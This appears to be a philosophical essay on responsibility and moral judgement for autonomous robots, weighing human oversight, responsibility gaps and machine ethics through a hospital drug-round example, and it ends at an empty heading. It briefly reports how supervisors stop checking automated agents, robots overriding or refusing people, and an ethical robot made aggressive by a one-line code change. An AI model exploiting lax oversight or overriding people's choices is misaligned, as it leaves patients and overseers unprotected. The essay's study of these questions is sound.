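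Different people or machines can catch errors, take responsibility and supply moral judgement. A second computer that checks each dose against the patient's records may catch more errors than a tired nurse, but nobody can hold it responsible. A medical director can take responsibility for every robot in the building without seeing a patient. A nurse who talks to each patient at ten in the evening supplies moral judgement four hours before the robot acts.

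A robot that acts alone needs a substitute for each of the human supervisor's jobs. To catch errors, engineers can add independent checks and cautious defaults, such as withholding a drug when the sensors disagree. Cautious defaults work better on a hospital ward than on a warship, where holding fire could kill the crew. The hospital can also name someone in advance to answer for what the robot does. Moral judgement is harder to replace. Designers can make moral judgements in advance only for situations they foresee, and in other situations the robot would need what Wallach and Allen call functional morality.

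### Supervisors in name only

How good these substitutes have to be depends on how well human supervisors do the same jobs. Psychologists have known for decades that people are poor at supervising reliable machines. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave volunteers a computerised monitoring task, some with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and some without. The volunteers without the aid did better. Those with it missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its advice even when other, fully accurate indicators contradicted it. This tendency to trust a machine over the available evidence is called automation bias.

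Practice does not necessarily make people better supervisors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, return to what Bainbridge called the "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a system can do, the less its operator practises the task and follows what the system is doing, so the operator is least prepared when the system most needs help. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying attention to them. They report research in which even experienced programmers overseeing coding agents trusted an agent's plan to predict what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

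Mitchell and colleagues argue for a position and report no experiment of their own, and they mostly discuss software. But a nurse who has watched a robot give hundreds of correct doses has much the same reason to stop checking.

Designers sometimes try to help supervisors by narrowing their choices. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects supervisors' sense of moral responsibility. The 274 participants, recruited online, each watched ten 40-second videos from an autonomous delivery drone. In each video the drone got into trouble, for instance because of bad weather, and an alarm sounded. Participants then had up to seven seconds to choose one of six listed actions or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI either left all six actions selectable or greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. For the first nine videos, the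 correct action was always available. For the last, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience a failure before they answered questions about responsibility.

Participants who could select only one action made better and faster decisions than the others. Reducing the options from six to four or two made no detectable difference to accuracy. But participants with one option also felt less morally responsible for the crash, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. So the only restriction that helped people do a supervisor's first job, catching errors, also weakened their sense that they were doing the third, answering for the outcome. Participants with one option could still have rejected it, but few did, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone.

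The experiment measured how responsible people felt, which may differ from how responsible they were. The participants were not trained overseers, and no real drone crashed. The AI's advice was accurate in the nine rounds that counted towards accuracy, so the results do not show how often people would have accepted bad advice when a better option was available. Faas and colleagues write in their abstract that ratings of the AI's own responsibility did not differ between the groups, but in their results they report a significant difference between the group with one option and the group with six.

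Why should anyone require human oversight if the human improves the outcome only when left without a meaningful choice? One possible answer is that the human is there to take the blame. For example, a hospital could give a nurse a screen with a single "confirm" button and hold the nurse responsible for every dose, even though the nurse had no real chance to prevent a mistake.

### What European law requires

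The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Baum and colleagues explain that, under Article 14, overseers must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of a system and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. Mitchell and colleagues add that overseers must be able to stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's outputs, intervene, and override or reverse what it does. The oversight must be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

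None of this requires a human to approve every action. Baum and colleagues argue that oversight arranged in advance may satisfy the article, although courts and regulators would have to decide case by case. For the ward robot, the hospital would need at least to ensure that somebody could understand and override it. Ensuring that this person notices when to override it is harder. Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance frameworks contain little about whether overseers can realistically meet the frameworks' requirements at each decision.

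These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, so it probably applies to the ward robot. The Act does not cover systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes, so it would not apply to the ship's gun.

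### Meaningful human control

In the debate over autonomous weapons, campaigners said that humans must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, a standard that requires more than somebody being present. Engineers and policy-makers had no detailed account of what this meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to supply one that would also cover cars, hospital robots and other civilian machines.

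Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of human responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. On this theory, a person has the control that responsibility requires if the process behind her action responds to reasons and is her own. A man with agoraphobia may see that he ought to go out and help somebody in the street, but his phobia stops him from acting on that reason, so the process behind his behaviour does not respond to reasons well enough. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons perfectly well, but they are somebody else's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a robot as part of the process through which people act, and adapt both requirements to it.

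The first becomes the *tracking* condition, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or facts were different, its behaviour would be too. They illustrate a failure of tracking with an image classifier that learnt to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on new pictures, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. Its good results hid the fact that it was tracking the background instead of the animal, and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

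The second becomes the *tracing* condition, which requires that people be able to trace what a robot does to at least one human who designed, deployed or used it. That person must be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may legitimately blame them for its effects. Similarly, people blame a drunk driver for a crash even if he was too drunk to control the car, because they can trace the crash to his decision to drink.

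The hospital could test whether the ward robot tracks the right reasons by varying the case. If the woman asks for the sedative, the robot should give it. If she refuses and is plainly lucid, it should withhold it. If she refuses while insisting that she is at a railway station, with one leg over the bed rail, a good nurse would do something else, such as staying with her and calling a doctor. A robot that only works through the pharmacy's list would fail the test, because it would inject her in all three cases. One that locks the syringe when it hears "no" would do better in the second case but would treat the third the same way.

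The result also depends on whose reasons are relevant. The doctor prescribed the sedative so that the woman would sleep, the hospital presumably lets lucid patients refuse treatment, and the woman wants to be left alone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the tracking condition may still disagree about which of these reasons the robot should track. They say that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful human control over it, because it does what he wants. In their view, meaningful control is necessary but does not guarantee that the machine treats anyone well.

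The robot could fail the tracing condition even if everyone involved were conscientious. Suppose its engineers know it often misses whispered refusals, but assume the nurses are responsible for dealing with them. The ward manager accepts responsibility for the robot, but believes it recognises every refusal. The condition requires someone who both knows the robot's limits and accepts responsibility for it, and nobody here does both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same failure with weapons, where programmers know a system's limits but think the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander overestimates the system. Their remedies include better training and clearer roles, as well as better machines.

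The hospital could also change the robot's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might stay under meaningful control if it has a separate lane. Similarly, the hospital could keep sedatives off the robot's list, or have a nurse ask each patient about them at bedtime. Either would be much easier than teaching a robot to judge whether somebody is confused, although patients asked at bedtime can still change their minds later.

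Under either condition, a robot may be under control while no one is watching it. In the debate over autonomous weapons, some scholars insist that a human must initiate each attack close to the time it happens, while Roorda thinks it is enough for commanders to follow proper targeting procedures beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can control a weapon from a distance, but doubt that existing procedures ensure that they do. Before deploying such a weapon, a general would have to assess how it would perform in that particular place, whether staff could switch it off and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. Making the general responsible for these assessments would not ensure that he understood enough to make them.

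### The responsibility gap

When nobody meets the tracing condition, a machine may cause a harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible. Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*. People usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does, but if the brakes of a well-maintained lorry fail without warning, they excuse the driver because he or she could no longer control it.

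Matthias argues that this excuse applies to everyone when a machine can learn. He holds that people can be responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict it. The maker and operator of a learning machine cannot, in principle, do so, and so neither is responsible. Since he thinks it unrealistic for society to give up such machines, he concludes that it faces a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

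The premise about prediction is too strong if it requires people to foresee each particular act. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground is responsible when it bites a child, because she could foresee that kind of harm even if she could not predict which child it would bite. The hospital can likewise predict that some patient will refuse a sedative at two in the morning, even if it cannot predict which one. Matthias's argument works better for kinds of harm that nobody had reason to expect.

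In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes a moral argument about war that depends on more than prediction. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has identified them correctly. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face a war crime charge.

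Sparrow starts from the premise that people may fight a war justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths they cause. He argues that killing enemies without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for the killing and the reasons for it. He then considers the three obvious candidates for bearing that responsibility.

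The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. And if the system learns and makes its own choices, the programmers could neither predict nor control what it did. Sparrow compares them to parents, who are not held responsible for what their adult children do.

The commander seems a better candidate for blame. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts that some shells may miss their targets and is responsible if they do. Sparrow replies that this comparison treats a supposedly smart weapon as if it were merely an inaccurate one. If the machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence its actions but do not determine them, and it becomes unfair to blame the officer for what the machine does.

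Sparrow thinks the machine cannot be held responsible either, because people must at least be able to imagine punishing whoever they hold responsible, and punishment requires suffering. An army could lock up or damage a robot, but the robot would not suffer in a way that could satisfy a grieving relative. If none of the candidates can be held responsible, he concludes, it is wrong to use the weapon.

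Lawyers face similar difficulties. Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that it would usually be unreasonable to punish programmers or manufacturers for crimes they neither intended nor foresaw. The law holds commanders responsible for a subordinate's crime only if they knew or should have known of it and failed to prevent or punish it. This doctrine is hard to apply to robots because a robot lacks the mental state that a crime requires.

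Much of Sparrow's argument depends on the commander having an excuse, and that excuse looks weaker than he suggests. If a commander knows that a weapon may sometimes choose to bomb people who are surrendering, and sends it out anyway, she has made a reckless decision of her own, and it would be a poor defence that she did not choose the particular victims. She has a much better excuse if she tested the weapon carefully, had good evidence that it would not attack people who were surrendering, and used it where it had always worked. A real gap in responsibility is therefore most likely to arise when everyone has been careful.

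### Is limited autonomy the worst case?

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers. Children can make many decisions, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them. But the children do not understand the moral significance of killing well enough to deserve punishment. He thinks machines may likewise become too independent for others to be responsible for their actions, while still being too limited to be held responsible themselves. He finds it easy to imagine robots reaching this stage but hard to imagine them becoming full moral agents.

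This suggests that limited autonomy combines the disadvantages of tools and people. People can blame whoever swings a hammer, and they can blame free adults for what they do, but it seems that they can blame neither the ward robot nor whoever uses it.

But Sparrow is thinking of machines with much more autonomy than the ward robot. He says that existing weapons that only find their own way to a target raise no new ethical questions. In his view, others are relieved of responsibility because an agent acts on ends of its own. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, therefore restrict his argument to robots that choose their own ends but cannot suffer. They consider it irrelevant to the semi-autonomous military robots of their day, because one could always hold humans responsible for programming the robots or deciding to activate them.

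On this reading, a robot with limited autonomy, as defined here, escapes the gap because others set its goals. This needs a small qualification, because the ward robot can still choose a means that nobody intended, such as injecting a woman it failed to understand. But in doing so it is more like an artillery shell that goes astray than a grown-up child who leaves home. The hospital chose the goal, put the robot on the ward and decided how often to check it, and people can hold the hospital responsible for those choices.

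The comparison with child soldiers may count against Sparrow. He says that when child armies kill civilians, no one is responsible. Most people would blame the warlord who gave a twelve-year-old a rifle, and blame him more because the child could not be expected to know better. If they are right, sending out an agent that cannot be held responsible can increase the sender's responsibility.

Limited autonomy is therefore the worst case only if the people who deploy the robot have a good excuse. That excuse can come from the robot's learning, secrecy, a long chain of suppliers, or a division of labour in which everybody assumes that somebody else has checked.

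### Closing the gap, or living with it

When everyone has an excuse, Champagne and Tonkens propose that someone accept responsibility in advance, which they call "blank check" responsibility. Before the army deploys autonomous robots, a general or president would voluntarily and publicly agree to take the praise or blame for whatever the robots do, and to accept any punishment. They compare this to a ship's captain, who answers for her officers even when no clear causal chain connects her to what they did. If no one suitable is willing to agree, they argue, the army should not use the robots.

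A contract in which the commander accepts blame for what the robots do would answer Sparrow's complaint that blaming her is unfair, since she knew the terms and agreed to them. It would also give her a strong reason to have the robots tested. But she could accept blame without deserving it. If a murderer's innocent brother volunteered to go to prison in his place, a court would not conclude that the brother was guilty. The commander also couldn't explain why the robot bombed the prisoners, which is part of what Sparrow says their relatives are owed. The contract is most convincing as a basis for blame if she could also inspect the robots and refuse to deploy them, but then people could hold her responsible for using that power badly even without a contract.

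Strict liability makes someone pay for a harm even if they were not at fault, and it applies whether or not anyone volunteers to take responsibility. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note, it requires only a fairly simple causal connection, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act otherwise. A court could therefore order the hospital to compensate the woman without finding that anyone had behaved badly. This would help her, but it would not meet Sparrow's demand that someone be morally responsible.

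Baum and colleagues propose a moral counterpart, "strict moral answerability", under which people who deploy an autonomous system owe an explanation for harms their role required them to guard against, whether or not they were at fault. They may be able to justify what happened by showing it was not wrong, or excuse it by showing they could not have known better. They deserve blame only if they can do neither. The woman on the ward would be entitled to demand an answer because the hospital had a duty to protect her.

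The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people cannot owe an answer for a harm if they had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply, which distinguishes two kinds of opportunity. The pharmacist was asleep at two in the morning and had no chance to respond then, but had an earlier chance to take precautions against this type of harm. Taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against it.

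This reply is persuasive for foreseeable types of harm, such as drugging a patient who refuses. It is less persuasive for a harm too strange for any precaution to have been aimed at it, though the same would be true if a human had been present. Baum and colleagues expect their account to make too many people answerable. The hospital may owe an explanation of its instructions while the manufacturer owes one for a machine that did not follow them, and neither can reduce its share by pointing to the other. This fits the three jobs of supervision well, because the woman can question someone without anyone having to assume that this person was watching.

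Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap to close. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, attributes this denial to Tigard and a mixed position to Königs, who accepts that gaps may exist but asks why they would be a problem. Champagne thinks only Tigard's position is consistent, because calling something a responsibility gap already implies that responsibility is missing where it ought to be. He may be settling the matter by definition. Deaths in a storm are terrible even when nobody is responsible and there is no responsibility gap, so Königs can still ask why harm caused by a careful hospital's robot is different, though the obvious difference is that the hospital chose to put the robot there.

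*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* goes further and argues that such gaps are sometimes welcome. Some moral choices are tragic because every option sacrifices something important, and delegating them to a machine may spare people a heavy burden. A doctor deciding which of two patients gets the last ventilator might be glad not to live with the decision. But the patient who dies has an interest in the decision too, and her family may not accept that the doctor's relief justifies having nobody to answer for it. The argument also hardly applies to the woman on the ward, since there was nothing tragic about letting her stay awake until the nurse came.

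The remaining reply is that robots themselves might one day deserve blame. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* addresses what it calls the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. According to Champagne and Tonkens, Lokhorst and van den Hoven suggest that engineers might give robots the capacity to suffer, or reprogram a violent robot so that it does not repeat the act. Reprogramming would protect future victims, but nobody would have answered for the first attack. Sparrow accepts that a robot that could suffer might be a proper subject of punishment. But he points out that people would then have to care about its death as they care about a soldier's, which would defeat the purpose of sending robots to war in soldiers' place.

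## The argument that a robot with limited autonomy must take those affected into account

If the ward robot injects the woman against her will, the hospital can explain itself and a court can award her compensation, but she will still have spent the night on a drug she had refused. Allen and colleagues argue that knowing whom to blame is therefore not enough, and that the robot must consider possible harm when it chooses what to do.

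### The argument in steps

Their argument takes up only a few sentences. Written out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The robot acts without human input in situations that its designers did not foresee in detail.
2. Some of the actions open to it in those situations would harm people.
3. Nobody can blame the robot, but its blamelessness does not protect the people it might harm.
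4. In a situation that nobody foresaw in detail, the robot will reliably avoid harming people only if it registers the possible harm and this can change its choice.
5. Therefore, if the robot is to act alone in such situations without harming people, it must register possible harm and choose accordingly.

The argument needs the word "reliably" because a robot can also spare people by luck.

This argument doesn't require the robot to have consciousness, free will or complete autonomy. Allen and colleagues postpone the question of whether a machine can be genuinely ethical, and ask only for machines that behave as if they were moral agents. They say these machines must be "self-governing", but by this they mean able to assess whether the available options are ethically acceptable. The ward robot could do that while working through the pharmacy's list.

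The hospital can satisfy the argument either by giving the robot the ability to take patients into account or by no longer leaving it alone with them. Allen and colleagues accept that if engineers cannot make machines that handle these decisions, people should rely less on autonomous systems and intervene more themselves. The argument also does not show that a robot with this ability would be good enough to act alone, since it might recognize a possible harm and still misjudge it.

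The argument as stated is about harm, and the woman might not be harmed. She might sleep well and wake with her stitches intact, and the robot would still have wronged her by overriding her refusal. The argument covers her only if "harm" includes wronging people. Allen and colleagues would probably accept this broader meaning, since they also want artificial agents to respect privacy, civil rights and individual liberty.

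### What the robot would have to represent

An internal moral consideration is a representation, in the robot's decision procedure, of how an action affects someone, and it can change what the robot does. If the ward robot logged the woman's refusal and injected her anyway, the log entry would not count as a moral consideration, because the robot would have done the same without it. A flat battery that prevented the injection would not count either, because it would not represent anything about her.

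The robot has to at least detect who is affected. On the ward, this means the woman and the patients further down the corridor, who wait for their medicines while the robot stays at her bed.

The robot then has to represent what matters to these people, including their welfare, consent and rights. It cannot treat consent as just another part of welfare, because if a refusal counted only as some unhappiness, the robot would inject any unwilling patient who would benefit enough from a good night's sleep.

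The robot must also give these considerations some weight against its task. Allen and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which a system must never violate, from soft ones, which it may stretch to meet other goals. Finishing the round by four o'clock is presumably a soft constraint. If the woman's refusal is also a soft constraint, a high enough risk to her stitches could outweigh it. If it is a hard constraint, the robot will also obey a patient who refuses because she thinks the syringe is a snake.

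Finally, the robot has to recognise when a case exceeds its competence. Allen and colleagues use the term "bounded morality" for a system that behaves inoffensively as long as every situation fits the general constraints its designers predicted. Such a robot must be able to detect when a situation falls outside those constraints, or it will treat a delirious patient the same way as a lucid one.

Ordinary safety engineering needs much less information about the people affected. Suppose the robot's wheels lock whenever a sensor detects something half a metre ahead. The robot should not run into a patient, a drip stand or a wall, so the same stop works for all three. But the drug enters the woman's line in the same way whether or not she has agreed to it. A sensor that measures only distance and force cannot distinguish a permissible injection from a wrongful one, so the robot needs information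 about what she wants and whether she is able to decide.

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) includes a similar case from Fabio Fossa. He imagines a patient in the future whose illness has weakened her body but not her judgement. She decides to stop eating and let herself die, but her robot carer keeps feeding her, without ever hurting her physically. The robot has done nothing wrong in terms of safety.

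### Could designers narrow the task?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) wrote the critique that these researchers were answering, *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They use "artificial moral agents" to mean robots that reason morally about a situation, beyond questions of safety and security, without real-time human input. They examine the reasons researchers have given for building such robots and find them all inadequate.

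One of those reasons is the claim that designers cannot foresee what a complex robot will do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that people can restrict where it works. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, may not know which move it will make next, but this raises no moral problem because it can only place stones on a board. People already protect themselves from simpler machines in this way, for instance by not using chainsaws in daycare centres.

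The AlphaGo example supports the premise about foresight as much as it undermines it. Even a chess program can beat its programmers, and they could not have achieved this by planning every move. They give it procedures for choosing moves and find out what it chooses when it plays. If similar procedures controlled a robot carrying a syringe around a hospital ward, its designers would be no better at predicting its actions, and some of those actions would affect patients.

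Even defenders of machine ethics disagree about how much moral reasoning a robot needs to cope with this. Alejandro Rosas, another co-author, thinks that today's care robots can manage with rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x". The designers derive these rules from ethical principles, and the robot represents only the facts. In his view, machines will need their own moral reasoning once they can learn about any subject and move freely through the world. He allows that a robot might need some earlier, within a limited domain, if its job included making patients feel cared for.

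For the ward robot, one such rule might be "if the patient refuses and is lucid, withhold the drug". The designers have done all the moral reasoning, but the robot still has to establish whether the woman is refusing and whether she is lucid, and its findings determine whether it injects her. That already amounts to a simple internal moral consideration. Rosas is therefore disputing the claim that the robot must also reason from moral principles, which is stronger than the argument's conclusion.

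The hospital can decide in advance how the robot should treat lucid and confused patients, but it cannot know in advance whether this woman will be lucid or confused at two in the morning. Someone or something has to assess that at her bedside.

Narrowing the task can remove even this need, but doing so has drawbacks. Robbins later called the approach "envelopment". A dishwasher, for example, works inside a box, so it cannot hit anyone, whereas a humanoid robot washing dishes at a sink might. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan examine what this would mean for self-driving cars. The cars would need their own zones, with no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers, and special signs that they could read in any weather. Outside these zones, people would still face human drivers, who may well be more dangerous than self-driving cars. Even inside the zones, a car could break down in front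 of another, or an animal could get through the barrier.

The hospital's equivalent of a dishwasher might be a locked dispenser beside each bed that releases the prescribed sedative when the patient presses a button. A patient who does not want the drug leaves the button alone, so the dispenser does not need to represent refusal. This would solve the woman's problem, but it would not help patients who are too weak or confused to press a button, and they may be the patients the hospital most wanted a robot for.

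### Could the law and the owner decide instead?

Etzioni and Etzioni would leave most of a machine's moral questions to the law and its owner. A car has to stop at a stop sign, for instance, and does not need to consider whether stopping is right. Where the law leaves the choice to individuals, such as whether to pick up a hitchhiker, the car can follow its owner's preferences.

Since most people never change a machine's default settings, Etzioni and Etzioni propose an "ethics bot" that would infer the owner's moral preferences from her behavior. If she buys recycled paper and donates to an environmental charity, the bot might set her car to use the air conditioning only in hot weather. They regard the Nest thermostat as a very simple ethics bot, because it observes a household for a week and then sets the temperature to suit the people in it. They are not worried that a bot might copy harmful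 preferences, because it would decide only matters that the law leaves open, and society has judged that these do no significant harm.

That leaves freak events, such as the metallic balloon that flew in front of a driverless car and confused it. Etzioni and Etzioni would let the machine choose at random who gets hurt and have no-fault insurance compensate the victim. They think such choices are very rare, and point out that there were only 77 injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads in 2013.

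Their proposal works best when the machine follows the preferences of the person it affects. The ward robot belongs to the hospital, and an ethics bot that studied the hospital might conclude that the hospital prefers quiet nights. The woman would have to rely on the law, which presumably lets lucid patients refuse treatment. The robot's makers can learn from the law how much weight to give a refusal, but the robot still has to recognise the refusal and judge whether the patient is lucid.

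Random choice does not suit the ward either. Patients often refuse drugs, and it would be absurd for a robot to decide at random when the woman has just told it what she wants. Insurance would pay her only after the injection, too late to protect her.

Etzioni and Etzioni would prefer machines to work as partners with people. A robot in a care home, for example, could remind residents to take their medicines and alert staff if someone left the room. The ward robot is this kind of partner unless it calls the nurse and nobody answers.

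### Could the robot stop, or hand the decision over?

Engineers have long protected people from machines that cannot care about them. A lift door has a sensor that keeps it from closing on anyone, and a lawnmower has a guard over its blades. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask why robots should be different. They argue that a robot designed only to prevent harm should be called safe, since calling it "moral" encourages users to believe that it cares about them.

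Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster only needs to be safe, but they describe three kinds of case where safety is not enough. The first is harm through inaction, since a safe robot will not knock somebody into a river but also will not pull her out. The second is a conflict between different people's safety, as when a robot triage nurse does not have enough medicine for everyone who needs it. The third is a conflict between safety and another value, such as a patient's right to refuse her medication. In all three, they think the robot needs moral considerations only if handing the decision to a human would be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate.

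A designer could try to avoid all three by having the robot freeze whenever a situation called for moral judgement. Fossa objects that such a machine would no longer function autonomously and would lose its appeal. That may matter to a manufacturer, but a stronger objection is that freezing can hurt patients. A robot that froze beside the woman's bed would leave the next patient without his painkillers. To freeze at the right moment, the robot would also have to recognise that a situation called for moral judgement, so it would still need to detect who was affected and how.

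Handing the decision to a human has similar limits. Allen and colleagues ask whether a machine should pass responsibility to its human controllers whenever every option it can find might harm somebody, and whether such a machine would be autonomous enough to be useful. The ward robot tries to hand over its decision, but the nurse is busy.

A fixed default is a more promising alternative. The hospital could instruct the robot to withhold a drug and keep calling whenever a patient seems to refuse. This would sometimes be a mistake, because a confused patient might climb out of bed in the meantime. But for most patients, a delayed sedative means only a bad night, whereas drugging a lucid patient against her will is a serious wrong. The robot would have to recognise refusals but not weigh them against other considerations.

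The same default could be fatal with another drug. Suppose a diabetic patient's blood sugar has fallen so low that she is confused, and she pushes the robot away when it tries to give her glucose. The glucose would clear her head, and if the robot waits for a nurse, she may suffer brain damage or die. A rule of injecting every patient who resists would be no better, because some of them are lucid. If no default is tolerable in nearly all cases, the robot has to tell confused patients from lucid ones. The premise that a robot can reliably prevent harm only if it registers harm is therefore too strong in general, but it holds for cases like this one.

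Poulsen would combine safe design with moral considerations and always put safety first. In his example, an autonomous wheelchair stops when its sensors detect an obstacle, but it also lets an impatient user take over the steering, because she values her independence. If she is about to hit something, it locks her out of the controls until it has dealt with the danger. This order of priorities works well for a wheelchair, since being locked out takes away only a little of the user's freedom. On the ward, it could lead to the wrong decision, because a robot that always put the woman's physical safety first would inject her if the sedative would keep her from tearing her stitches.

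### The other reasons for building moral machines

The two reasons that bear directly on the argument's premises are preventing harm and coping with complexity. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also reject several others, and the replies show how little machine ethicists agree with each other.

One argument for artificial moral agents is that they are inevitable, because robots will increasingly work where lives are at stake. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. Nobody expects a therapy dog in a care home to reason about ethics. Similarly, an AI system called Corti uses an emergency caller's speech and breathing to estimate whether someone is having a heart attack, but the human operator decides what to do. Fossa replies that Corti proves little because it is not autonomous. He argues that if a task requires moral agency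 when a person does it, automating the whole task gives the machine a moral role.

The two sides disagree less here than they seem to. Fossa accepts that people could forbid such automation, though he thinks it naive to expect them to decide on purely moral grounds. Alan Winfield, a roboticist among the co-authors, agrees with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that explicit ethical agents are not inevitable. The hospital could have the ward robot bring the sedative to the bedside for a nurse to inject, which would give it a role like Corti's. The robot has a moral role only because the hospital chose to let it give the injection unsupervised.

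Some machine ethicists hope that the public would trust moral machines. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that people can trust a machine rather than just rely on it, because people feel disappointed but not betrayed when a machine fails. They also find it inconsistent to say that robots need morality because they are unpredictable and then ask people to trust them. Formosa and Ryan distinguish trust based on predictability from trust based on understanding why someone acts. Making a machine moral might increase the second kind of trust but reduce the first. For example, people know that an ordinary bomb will explode, but a weapon with ethical constraints might not if it detects a child.

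Winfield would wait for field trials before believing that moral machines increase trust. He cares more about whether a robot can explain itself. He thinks an elderly woman should be able to ask her care robot why it did something, or what it would do if she forgot her medicine, and get an answer in plain language. This would be useful on the ward too, because a patient who heard in the evening how the robot handles refusals could object before it reached her bed. Baum and colleagues propose that hospitals owe patients an explanation, but that would help her only after the robot had acted.

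Another reason given for building moral machines is that they could refuse to take part in wrongdoing. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe a woman who has been drinking at home with her partner. He becomes violent and she runs to her car, but its breathalyser will not let the engine start. They also ask whether a robot should bring an elderly person a fourth glass of wine. They think machines should not constrain people in this way, because the right answer is often unclear and depends on context.

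Formosa and Ryan reply that the ordinary breathalyser also constrains the woman, regardless of her situation. They are right that a fixed rule is not neutral. But if a car would start for anyone who appeared to be escaping violence, drunk drivers could learn to give that impression. Poulsen, who favours moral considerations in care robots, would leave them out of breathalysers because they could interfere with the device's main purpose of keeping people safe.

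Erica Neely thinks that whether a robot should fetch someone a glass of wine depends on what the robot is for. If it only replaces the person's hands, it should fetch the glass, just as a grabbing stick would pick up whatever its owner pointed it at. If the person agreed to have it look after their health, it might refuse, although patients keep the right to turn down treatment, and comfort may matter more than health to someone who is dying.

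People could also misuse moral machines. Winfield reports that he and a colleague made an ethical robot competitive or aggressive by changing less than one line of code. Hackers can tamper with any robot, but Winfield considers ethical robots unusually vulnerable because so much depends on a few lines. The argument of Allen and colleagues omits this risk, which a hospital would have to weigh against whatever protection the robot's moral considerations gave its patients.

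The most ambitious claim is that machines could be better at morality than people, because they do not get tired, angry or selfish. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that this assumes a moral standard that people can know, that good moral judgement may require emotions, and that people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them. Formosa and Ryan answer with the example of a driver who must either hit a child or swerve into a tree and die. The driver can only react by instinct, whereas a car's computer may have time to take both people into account. This advantage is modest, and it does not show that the computer would give either person the right weight. Formosa and Ryan take the loss of moral skill more seriously, but think it depends on how many decisions people hand over.

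The last reason is that trying to build moral machines teaches people about morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt this, since people do not reason by applying ethical theories. Formosa and Ryan point to Susan and Michael Anderson, who say that their work with machine learning uncovered a principle of medical ethics that was implicit in experts' judgements but nobody had stated. Even if building such machines does teach people about morality, that is a reason to build them in a laboratory, not to use them on a hospital ward. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would allow the laboratory work, because their proposed moratorium covers only the sale of robots that supposedly reason ethically. Winfield called the moratorium premature in 2019, when the only explicit ethical agents were laboratory prototypes.

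### Decisions to keep from robots

Some machine ethicists accept that robots may need moral considerations but would still not let them make certain decisions. They propose three guidelines: moral machines should promote people's autonomy and not interfere with it, machines should not make life-and-death decisions, and humans must always take responsibility in a substantial sense.

The guideline on autonomy supports the woman's refusal if she is lucid. It is less helpful if she is confused, because respecting what she says now may mean ignoring what she would want if she were thinking clearly. The guideline works best for users who are of sound mind and need only physical help. A robot in such a user's home could learn whether she cares more about her privacy or about avoiding health risks, and weigh the two as she would.

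Under the ban on life-and-death decisions, the ship's gun may not decide for itself whether to fire on the boat. The ban would also restrict self-driving cars if their programmers had to specify in advance whom a car should hit when it could not avoid everyone. One objection is that people can also die because a machine does nothing. If the boat is full of explosives and the gun does not fire, the ship's crew will die because of the ban. But then the people who imposed the ban will have made that choice, and others can ask them to defend it.

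The guideline on responsibility requires much the same as the tracing condition, so a nurse who started the robot's round without knowing how it treats refusals would not satisfy the guideline.

The Andersons would instead keep a machine from acting autonomously in any domain where there is no consensus about how it should behave. This would let robots make some serious decisions on which most ethicists agree, but not some minor ones on which ethicists disagree. It seems a sensible test of whether designers know what to build, but it does not show that the robot can recognise the facts on which the agreed answer depends.

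### When the argument succeeds

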